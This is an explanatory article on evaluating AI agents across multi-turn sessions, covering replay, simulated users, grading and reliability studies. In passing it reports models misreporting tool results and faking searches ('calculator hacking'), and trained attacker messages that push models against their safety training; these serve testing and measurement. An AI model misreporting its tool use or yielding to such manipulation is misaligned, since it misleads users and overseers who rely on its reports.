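# Testing AI agents over whole sessions: simulated users, replayed tool results and the grading of actions

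## What an agent session contains and what a test must supply

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as looking up a record, editing a file, sending an email or paying out money. Companies use agents to answer customers and write code, and they test them before giving them access to real accounts. The older way to test a language model is to send it a fixed prompt, written beforehand, and grade its single response. This kind of static test input works well for a question with one right answer. But an agent works through a session, which is the whole exchange between user, agent and tools from the first message to the end, and what it ought to do late in a session depends on what it did earlier. To catch faults that depend on earlier steps, an evaluator has to reproduce the session, or a good part of it, and evaluators disagree about how to do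 this.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces output, so it cannot open a database itself. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs and outputs, and the model determines when to request one. The request, called a tool call, is structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other code runs the operation and returns the tool result. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that implements the tool.

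The harness is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a list of standing instructions, tool descriptions, some facts about the machine, and the user's message. It sends this list to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the list, and sends the list back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

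In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the list under the same identifier as the call, so the model can match the two. Eventually the model reports that it has added the diagram. Everything from the user's request to that report is one turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

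When the user writes again, the new message goes on the end of the list and the harness sends the whole list again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which developers reach Claude as stateless by default, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The model's only information about the session so far is the current list. That list may not record real events, because developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, according to the same documentation. A tester can therefore give a model a past in which it took no part, including actions by another model or a person, and observe what it does next.

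An agent test covers a model and a harness working together, though people often call it testing a model. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when a Codex session grows past a set length, the harness replaces the list that holds the conversation so far with a shorter one. If the shorter list omits a detail the model needs, the model may act wrongly in a case it might have got right in another harness.

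### Transcript and end state

A session leaves two kinds of evidence. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the database, files or accounts once the session is over. The two can conflict. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the standard example of an agent that tells the customer it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader would have to query the database to catch this failure, because the agent would pass on its last message alone.

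The guide also defines several terms that most of the field now uses. A task is one test, with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of what the agent did. It can be a program, a second language model or a human reviewer, and one task can have several graders. Anthropic also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which is the software that runs the tests, records each trial and adds up the grades.

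### A refund paid twice

One example is an online shop whose agent can look up orders, cancel them and issue refunds. Most of the setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a shop with tools such as `get_order_details` and `cancel_pending_order`. That shop's policy allows an agent to cancel an order only while its status is "pending". Cancelling triggers a full refund, which arrives immediately if the customer paid with a gift card and otherwise in five to seven business days. Customers who paid another way therefore don't see the money until days after the shop has issued the refund.

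A customer has two orders. She paid $40 for order A by credit card, and it is still pending. Order B cost $60, and the shop has delivered it. In her first message she asks the agent to cancel order A, says she no longer needs it, and tells the agent to go ahead. In her second she asks about the status of order B. In her third she asks, "Where is my refund?" Over these three turns the agent makes four tool calls.

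| Turn | Tool call | Tool result | Total refunded on order A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order_details(order_id="A")` | `{"status": "pending", "total": 40}` | $0 |
| 1 | `cancel_pending_order(order_id="A", reason="no longer needed")` | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund": 40, "arrives": "5 to 7 business days"}` | $40 |
| 2 | `get_order_details(order_id="B")` | `{"status": "delivered", "total": 60}` | $40 |
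| 3 | `issue_refund(order_id="A", amount=40)` | `{"status": "refunded", "amount": 40}` | $80 |

The last call was a mistake because the agent treated a question about a payment as a request for one. By the third turn, the model's list already included the result of the cancellation, with the amount and the waiting time. That was enough for the agent to reply correctly that the $40 was sent with the cancellation and should arrive within seven business days.

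*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls into reads, which leave the database unchanged, and writes, which change it. The two lookups here are reads. An unnecessary lookup in turn 3 would have done no harm, but the unnecessary write leaves the shop $40 short.

That write seems fine on its own, because the order exists, the amount matches the price, and the tool reports success. If the agent then tells the customer "I have refunded $40 to your card", the statement is true, which makes this case harder to spot than the phantom flight booking. A reader of the transcript has to compare the fourth call with the second to see the error. The error is obvious in the end state, which shows $80 of refunds on a $40 order.

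Many real systems would have stopped the second payment. Yao and colleagues' shop has no separate refund tool; `issue_refund` was added for this example and does not check for an earlier refund. *trajectory-judge*, a 2026 paper on grading agents, uses a tool of the same name that rejects an order that has already been refunded. In the simulated billing service of Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, refunds are idempotent, so repeating the same request has no further effect. Li writes that protection against a repeated action can sit in the model, the harness, or the tool's contract, meaning the rules by which the tool accepts or refuses a request. In this example the harness and the tool have no such protection, so only the model can prevent a second refund. The example is still easier than the cases Li studies, because the cancellation returned a clear result. In Li's cases, a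 request times out or returns an error, and the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through.

Now suppose a tester sends the same agent the static input "Where is my refund?" with an empty history. The model receives its instructions, the tool descriptions and the question, but no name or order number. A careful agent asks for these details, and the agent that would later have paid twice very probably does too, so both responses deserve a pass. A second refund also requires a first, and an empty session contains none, so no response to this input can contain the fault the tester wants to find.

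The tester could enrich the input with a message such as "I cancelled order A, where is my refund?" and a database that already shows A as cancelled, with its refund on record. That would be a useful test of whether the agent checks for an existing refund before issuing one. But in the example, the agent disregarded its own earlier action in the list, and the enriched prompt contains no such action. The original fault can recur only if the tester includes turns 1 and 2, with their calls and results. The tester then has to decide where those turns come from.

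### The three choices

A test of an agent session needs more than a prompt and an answer key. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, each task draws on a database, a set of tools and a written policy. It also has an instruction for a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, and a record of the database changes that a correct session makes. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent can't see this instruction, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. Other evaluators supply the same parts but differ mainly in who writes the earlier turns, where tool results come from, and what the grader checks.

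One way to supply the earlier turns is to take them from a recorded session, a method called fixed-prefix replay. The tester cuts the session at the point of interest (in the example, just after "Where is my refund?"), gives the tested agent everything before the cut, which is called the prefix, and grades only what the agent does next. This puts every agent in exactly the same situation, including one that has already caused trouble. However, the agent messages and actions in the prefix often came from another model or a person, and the tested agent might never have reached that situation on its own.

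The alternative is live simulation, a new session in which user messages and tool results depend on what the tested agent does. *ToolTurns* (2026) takes this approach, with a simulated user that answers clarifying questions and comes up with follow-ups, and contrasts it with earlier work on recorded dialogues. Each agent then has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Critics reply that a language model may imitate a customer poorly, and that two agents that have different conversations have not taken quite the same test.

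A session with a live agent and a scripted user lies between the two. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) supports both this and full simulation. As Allen explains in *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* (2026), a developer can write out the user's lines word for word, or supply a goal and a persona and let a simulated user improvise. Scripts go wrong when the agent does something the developer did not foresee. ADK's *User simulation* mentions an agent that needs two values from the user and may ask for them together or one at a time. The same problem can occur in the refund example. If the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" before it cancels order A, the scripted second line, about order B, does not answer the question. The agent may rightly not cancel A, and in the third line the user then asks about a refund that was never made.

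Tool results raise a separate problem, because the tested agent may make calls that nobody made in the recorded session. Suppose that in turn 3 a careful agent looks up order A again. The recording's only answer to that lookup is "pending", from turn 1, which is now false. A working copy of the shop's database would return "cancelled", if the tester had first set it to its state after turn 2. Yao and colleagues use a database and ordinary code, which respond consistently to whatever the agent calls but take effort to build. Chuang and colleagues use tool simulators, which are language models that write the result a tool would have returned, while another model tracks what the database would now contain. Simulators are quicker to set up and can cover tools that do not exist yet, but they may invent facts or contradict an earlier result. The tools in *ToolTurns* run on a layer that combines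 stored results with model-written ones.

A grader can check the end state, particular tool calls, or the whole transcript. Those who grade end states argue that many routes lead to a correct result and that a test should accept all of them. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which also deals with benchmarks for conversational agents, scores only the final state. Those who want to grade the route point out that an agent can reach the correct result improperly. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation violates the shop's policy but can still receive a full score.

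Checking the end state can also miss the double refund, depending on what the grader compares. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund task, one grader checks that the refund has the status "processed" and another checks that the agent called the refund tool for no more than $100. Two payments of $40 on the same order could satisfy both. Comparing the whole database with the expected one would reveal the extra refund.

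## Faults that appear only after several turns

The double refund depends on an earlier refund, so testers can't find it by sending one message to a fresh agent. Such a test misses other faults too. A customer may give her request in pieces, and the agent may guess the missing ones. The agent may build on its own earlier mistake, or lose track of something a tool returned. Some of the harness's code runs only after a session has grown long or sat idle. Late failures also happen because an agent that takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake. If that were the only reason, testers could measure how often single steps fail and calculate the failure rate for whole sessions.

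### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, and a single mistake ruins the session. Its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A second agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has a chance of about 0.82, so the first agent fails nearly twice as many sessions. A hundred one-step tests would produce about two failures for the first agent and one for the second, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.

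Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to estimate how long a task a model can finish. If p is the accuracy of one step and s is the success rate the user will accept, the longest task is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and 69 when p is 0.99.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a real agent. An agent that looks up the wrong order can usually look up the right one next, which makes 0.67 too pessimistic. Mistakes may also cluster in hard sessions. If half the sessions cause no errors and the other half have a step accuracy of 0.96, the average step accuracy is still 0.98, but about 72% of sessions have no errors. But accuracy may fall as a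 session goes on, which would make any forecast from one-step tests too optimistic.

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a decline with a simple addition task. The prompt pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would have reached that point without a mistake.

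The growing length of the text explains part of this. To see whether the models' own mistakes explained some of the rest, Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of the earlier answers in the history wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, even very large models that were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. The suggested explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

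Prompting the models to write out their reasoning before answering did not stop earlier errors from leading to later ones. The thinking versions of Qwen3, which were trained to reason through reinforcement learning, did not show this effect. They did as well at turn 100 after a history of nothing but errors as after one with none. The effect may therefore matter less for newer agents, although the test task, adding up numbers, leaves out most of what an agent deals with.

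Tool results are one of the things it leaves out. An agent may look up an order, misread a field the customer did not ask about, and still give a good answer. The misreading does no harm until a later request depends on that field. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a study by Pai and Xian in which a model carried information through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. The model miscounted the rounds, which it had to track implicitly. In the paper's own experiments, where the model wrote out a counter and read it back at every step, it did not make this mistake. This fits the refund example, where one field of a tool result from two turns back shows that the shop has already paid for order A.

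### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often leave things out of a request and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers models' performance by splitting up tasks with known answers. In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. They cut the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others give the rate, the target, the melting and some background. A simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn, picking whichever fits the model's last reply. A model that answers when it has the rate and the target but not the melting will say three hours, although the right answer to the full problem is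 five.

Each task ran in three conditions. The model received the original instruction in one message, all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, or the shards one at a time. The bulleted list is the important control because it gives the model the same reworded text as the third condition, only all at once. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

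The models kept 95% of their original score when they received the instruction as a bulleted list, but their scores fell by 39% on average when they received the same facts over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, scored 97.8 out of 100 at writing calls to other programs with the original instruction, 98.1 with the list, and 36.3 with the facts given one by one. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep those guesses even after receiving the real facts.

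Scores also varied more from run to run. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores. The gap more than doubled in the multi-turn condition, to about 50 points, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only about 16%. A model that fails one of these conversations can therefore often succeed at it on another run, so testing each session only once gives an unreliable result.

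Laban and colleagues present their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversation. Real users do not reveal exactly one fact at a time, but in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction in two was enough to cause a large drop in performance. The scoring, if anything, favoured the multi-turn condition, because it credited the best of several attempts. The experiment also provides little evidence about tool use. In the tasks about calling other programs, a grader compares the model's calls with a reference answer without running them, so the model never has to respond to a tool result.

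These early results come from models that are now old. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

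Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a much wider gap on tasks adapted from the same benchmark. Their eight models averaged 91.7% with the whole task in one message and 55.4% over several turns. They scored only the final response, so this is not directly comparable with the 2025 result. They also left out two kinds of task, captions and summaries, on which Li and colleagues saw smaller losses. Four of the newer models show how uneven the picture has become:

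| Model | Code, one message | Code, several turns | Program calls, one message | Program calls, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 87% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 95% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 98% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 94% | 38% |

Programming scores now barely drop when a request is spread over several messages, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding agents may be the reason. Training also seems able to raise the low scores on other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, to answer a spread-out request as it would answer the same request in one message, and its score on program calls over several turns rose from 40% to 83%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training five models on a similar principle and concludes that such training can largely close the gap that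 incomplete requests cause. A published figure for one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, and testers have to measure the agent they plan to use.

### The agent's own earlier replies

The sharding experiments show that models do worse over several turns, but they don't separate the effects of the user's piecemeal messages and the model's own replies. To separate them, Li and colleagues edited finished sessions. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model generate the last reply again.

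On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed sessions succeeded after editing, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since rerunning a session without any edit can also change its result. To check this, Li and colleagues compared edited versions of 40 sessions from one model, Qwen3-14B, with plain reruns. The edited versions scored about 36 points higher on average, but Li and colleagues had chosen sessions in which the model had already done badly.

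The average gain across all sessions was under 3 points, because removing the replies helped some tasks and hurt others. Scores on program calls rose by 22 points, but scores on code fell by 13, presumably because an earlier draft of a program gives the model something to build on. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 sessions that had gone wrong. In 64% of these sessions, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference. A tester who tidies a history before using it may therefore delete the one reply that caused the failure.

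### Requests that grow until they no longer make sense

In the sharding experiments, a correct answer exists from the start and the user slowly reveals the full request. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for conversations in which the request itself changes. In one scenario, a beginner asks for help with an inventory tracker in Excel. Over the next turns he adds barcode scanning, a link to his payment system, live updates across several shops, automatic orders to suppliers and a demand forecast. He then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. By then he is describing a large software project, and the correct reply is to tell him that the timeline won't work. Each request added only a little to the one before, so a model that judges only the latest message has no obvious reason to object.

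*TurnFlow* has 490 scenarios, each played out with a simulated user and graded pass or fail on the model's final response. The nine models passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of them. All nine did well at tracking explicit requirements as they changed, with pass rates between 87% and 96%. They averaged only about 25% on scenarios like the Excel tracker, and about the same on those in which later questions about details distract from a decision the user should reconsider.

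Some of these failures may come from flaws in the scenarios. Reviewers checked a sample of 100 scenarios and found that 87 met all their criteria for a sound test. The pass criteria are also judgments about good advice, and it could be reasonable to give the shopkeeper a timeline with warnings.

A further experiment makes it less likely that the models failed because the tasks were too hard. Chen and colleagues took *TurnFlow* scenarios that a model had failed consistently, put all the user's facts and constraints into a single prompt with the final question, and asked the model again. A substantial share of the failures disappeared. The model still passed most of the scenarios it had consistently passed before, so the rewording had not damaged the tasks. In scenarios like the Excel one, the models often noticed early that the user lacked the capacity for the project, then complied as the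 requests continued. With everything in one message, they were more likely to refuse or suggest something smaller.

This shows that the models could use the facts, but it doesn't isolate what went wrong in the conversation, because the single prompt removes the model's own concessions, shortens the text and puts the constraints right beside the question. Reminders during the conversation did little by comparison. On a subset of 200 scenarios, neither visible summaries nor prompts to track the user's situation raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%. *TurnFlow*, like the sharding experiments, tests conversation only. Its models have no tools, so it can detect bad advice but not wrong actions such as issuing a second refund.

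### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The failures described so far come from the model, but a harness can also have faults that appear late in a session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in detail one such fault in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic also caches the history, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If a session is idle for long enough, the cache drops it, and the next request has to process the whole history again. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make that request smaller. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full record.

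After a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Each request made Anthropic's servers keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the earlier blocks. If the user sent a follow-up while the model was using a tool, that started a new turn, and the model lost even the reasoning behind its current work. Users reported that the model forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

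The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic's staff had also used the product without catching the fault, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that they were using different builds from the public. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Two other changes had lowered quality in the same weeks, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

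To catch this bug, a test had to run the real harness, cross the idle hour, and then keep going. Most ways of testing an agent miss at least one of these:

| Test | Real harness builds the requests | Idle for over an hour | Several turns after the pause | Could show the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt sent to the model | No | No | No | No |
| Recorded history sent straight to the model | No | No | No | No |
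| Long session without a break | Yes | No | No | No |
| Session with a pause and one more turn | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Session with a pause and several more turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tester who writes out the message list and sends it to the model bypasses the code that contained the bug, even if the list comes from a real session that had been idle, because the tester, not the harness, selects which reasoning to include. A session of 300 turns without a pause runs the harness but never triggers the faulty code. Testing only one turn after a pause is not much better, since the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning at that point.

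A tester could avoid the hour's wait by moving the clock forward, or by loading a saved session with an old timestamp into the real harness and continuing from there. The task can be easy, because the tester only needs to log the requests and check whether reasoning from the first turn after the pause is still present on the third. This check is more sensitive than grading the finished code, since the model might repeat some work and still complete the job. The tester would still have had to use the same version and settings as the affected users, because the display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

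### Ordinary weaknesses that turn up late

A good number of the failures that appear late in a session could have happened at any point. A long session puts an agent in more situations than one prompt does, and some of those are hard wherever they occur. For example, one of the other two changes that hurt Claude Code was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic found the resulting 3% drop by running a broader set of evaluations, without having to leave a session idle for an hour.

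In some of the conversations tested by Chen and colleagues, the user proposes a change to the task and then rejects it. In one problem, a worker earns $0.80 per task. The user suggests $0.90 and then withdraws the suggestion, but GPT-5.6 Luna still uses $0.90. A rejected proposal lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points when the exchange took several turns, and by 7.5 points when the proposal and rejection were in a single message. The weakness is therefore mostly not specific to long conversations, and a static test input would have found it at a fraction of the cost.

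To sort such cases, the tester can put everything the agent needed to know into one message and run it several times, as Laban and colleagues did with their bulleted list and *TurnFlow* did with its single prompt. If the agent still fails, the weakness doesn't depend on the session, and a static test can check for it from then on. If the agent passes, something about the session contributed to the failure. The objection is right that not every late failure needs a session test to reproduce it, but the tester usually has to see the agent fail in a session first to know what to put in the single message. A single-message test will never reveal faults that depend on the session's history, such as the bug in Claude Code.

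Testers who keep a collection of old failures still need to look for new ones. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined fixed multi-turn test cases, including a set from February 2024 that checks whether a model gives in when a user wrongly tells it that its answer is mistaken. Models released within a year scored almost perfectly on it. Huang and colleagues then trained another model to write user messages that would make a particular target fail, learning from the target's replies. With a few thousand queries per task, these messages made a model give in 45% of the time, fail a test of remembering earlier details 19% of the time, and act against its safety training 77% of the time.

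Those percentages come from a search designed to cause failures, so they do not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter failures. The search found that the newer models still had the weakness, but different messages were now needed to trigger it. The models may well have improved on the kind of conversation in the old test cases. Those cases are still useful for checking that a known fault has not returned, but a perfect score on them gives little information about which late faults a new model has.

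## The case for freezing the session and grading the next action

When a tester has caught an agent paying a refund twice, the quickest way to check the next version for the same fault is fixed-prefix replay, with the recorded session cut just after "Where is my refund?". Amazon researchers have also built a benchmark on this method, and OpenAI uses it to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave.

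### What a frozen session controls

In a live session, each agent helps to create the situation it faces. If one agent asks the customer to confirm before cancelling order A and another cancels straight away, they have different histories by the third turn. If one of them then pays twice, the tester can't tell whether it makes worse decisions or faced a harder case. In a frozen session, both agents receive the same messages and tool results, so any difference in their next actions comes from the agents or from chance. Repeated runs show how much is chance.

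Replay also needs far fewer runs when the situation is rare. Suppose customers ask about a refund after a cancellation in one session out of 50, and the agent then pays again 5% of the time. That makes one double refund per 1,000 sessions, so seeing about ten would take about 10,000 live sessions. Replaying the cut session would take about 200 runs, each with a single response. Telling a simulated customer to ask about the refund every time would remove most of the difference. However, each run would still have to play the first two turns, and some agents would reach the third in a different state.

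Freezing the session also shows which decision went wrong. A live session with 40 tool calls may end in one failing grade, and someone has to read the transcript to find the cause. Partly for this reason, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) chose replay for *CONFETTI*, a benchmark built at Amazon. They also considered simulated users, whose mistakes can hide how well the model did, and user messages fixed in advance, which penalise an agent that takes a path the test's designer didn't expect. Replay gives the model the correct conversation up to the current point, so they can compare each prediction directly with a known answer.

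### Cutting and scoring a written conversation

The Amazon benchmark has 109 conversations. Linguists wrote them, including the agent's tool calls, with each linguist playing both the user and the agent. An internal Amazon model wrote the results of those calls. The tools cover tasks such as booking travel, managing meetings and answering questions about staff leave. Most conversations had to include an assigned difficulty, such as a user who changes her goal halfway through, leaves out information a tool needs, or asks for something no available tool can do.

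Alkhouli and colleagues cut the conversations at each point where the agent calls a function, which gives 506 examples. In each one, the tested model receives the earlier messages, the earlier calls with their results, and descriptions of the 3 to 25 functions it may use. It has to produce the next call. Every result the model sees comes from the record, so no function runs and the tester doesn't need a working copy of a travel-booking system.

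To score the call, a program parses it into a tree whose nodes are the function's name, the parameter names and their values. It compares each node with the linguist's reference call. Numbers and other non-text values must match exactly. Text can earn partial credit, since "visiting the Boston office" and "trip to Boston office" may both be good entries for the purpose of a journey. A separate model, AlignScore, estimates how well the two texts agree.

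Some requests need several calls in a row. To tell an employee how many days of holiday she has left, the agent first has to look up her employee number. Alkhouli and colleagues score a chain of J calls by multiplying the scores of the individual calls:

chain score = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_J

Here s_j is the score of call j when the history contains the correct version of every earlier call and its correct result. Suppose an agent has to find an employee's number, look up her remaining leave days and file a leave request, and its three calls score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chain score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, about half the average score of 0.73. It would be zero if any call scored zero.

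Supplying the correct earlier calls can make the chain score too high. If the agent misspells the employee's name in the first call, it may still get 0.9 for that call. In a live session, that lookup might return nobody or the wrong person, and the next two calls would be useless. In the frozen version, the record supplies the right number, so the agent can score 1 on both remaining calls and 0.9 overall. Alkhouli and colleagues also warn that the model may learn how to make the later calls from the correct history.

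The score can also be too low. An agent that makes a harmless extra lookup before filing the request loses most or all of the credit for that call, although in a live session it would probably have filed the request next. The product therefore summarises separate decisions and shouldn't be taken as the chance of finishing the job.

Examples in which the right answer is always a call can't include the double refund, where the agent should reply without paying anything. *CONFETTI* has a second set, of 663 agent responses, that covers such cases. Annotators labelled each response in the original conversations as giving information, asking for it, refusing, calling a function, or something else. A language model sorts the tested model's response into the same groups. An agent that issues a refund where the linguist's agent explained the first one would fail. Some of the tested models called functions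 when they should have answered or asked a question, but all the tested models date from 2024, so the scores are little guide to current agents.

Both sets depend on one writer's idea of the right next step. In the refund example, a careful agent might look up order A again before answering, but a comparison with the recorded reply would count that as a mistake. A tester can avoid this by checking only for the fault, so that a response fails if it issues a second refund and passes otherwise. The tester can then also use recordings in which the agent's original reply was wrong, or in which nobody has worked out the right one.

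### Forecasts from real conversations

Conversations that someone wrote for a test can't show how often a fault would occur among real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied replay to real conversations at OpenAI. They call the method deployment simulation, but the user's messages all come from the record and only the next response is new. It has five steps:

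1. The evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
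4. Language-model graders with fixed instructions check the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the evaluators compare the two rates.

Random sampling in the first step lets the tester forecast how often users will see a fault. If the prefixes are a fair sample of real conversations and the graders flag 20 responses in 100,000, that rate is a direct estimate of the rate in real use. The tester learns little about real use from a 5% failure rate on a set of hard prompts, because nobody knows how often such prompts turn up.

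The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the evidence is mainly about chat. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech. The other nine include faults that matter for agents, such as misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task. Five of the forecasts show how mixed the results were:

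| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled with the new model, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. Replay wrongly predicted large falls in fabricated facts and in calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Both rates rose. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, the worst of the 20, and Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay setup and the real product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating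 deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across several releases, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

Before a release, a developer may care most about whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. These hard prompts cover only forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate of a forbidden category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). When categories that the hard prompts don't cover were included, replay was right for 84% of changes this large.

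Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction. Without that category, replay is right in 9 cases out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7, so replay's lead is much smaller. But the extremism cases also show a weakness of fixed sets of hard prompts. Extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, and prompts that every model passes can't detect such an increase.

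Replay did no better on average than the even simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay, because they don't know before a release which categories will change. But a forecast of no change can never warn them of a rise, and such warnings are a main reason to test before release. A large forecast change is therefore worth investigating, though a small one may just be the method's error.

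The comparison also departed from Williams and colleagues' plan. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a mistake that had made the hard-prompt estimates worse. With the mistake corrected, replay led at predicting exact rates in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and they no longer describe that result as confirmatory.

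The audit for unknown faults has had only one real test. Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They ran this check afterwards, on a fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that an audit would catch rarer ones. It does show that replay can bring out behaviour absent from the recordings, since GPT-5.1 showed the fault while continuing conversations recorded with a model that did not have it.

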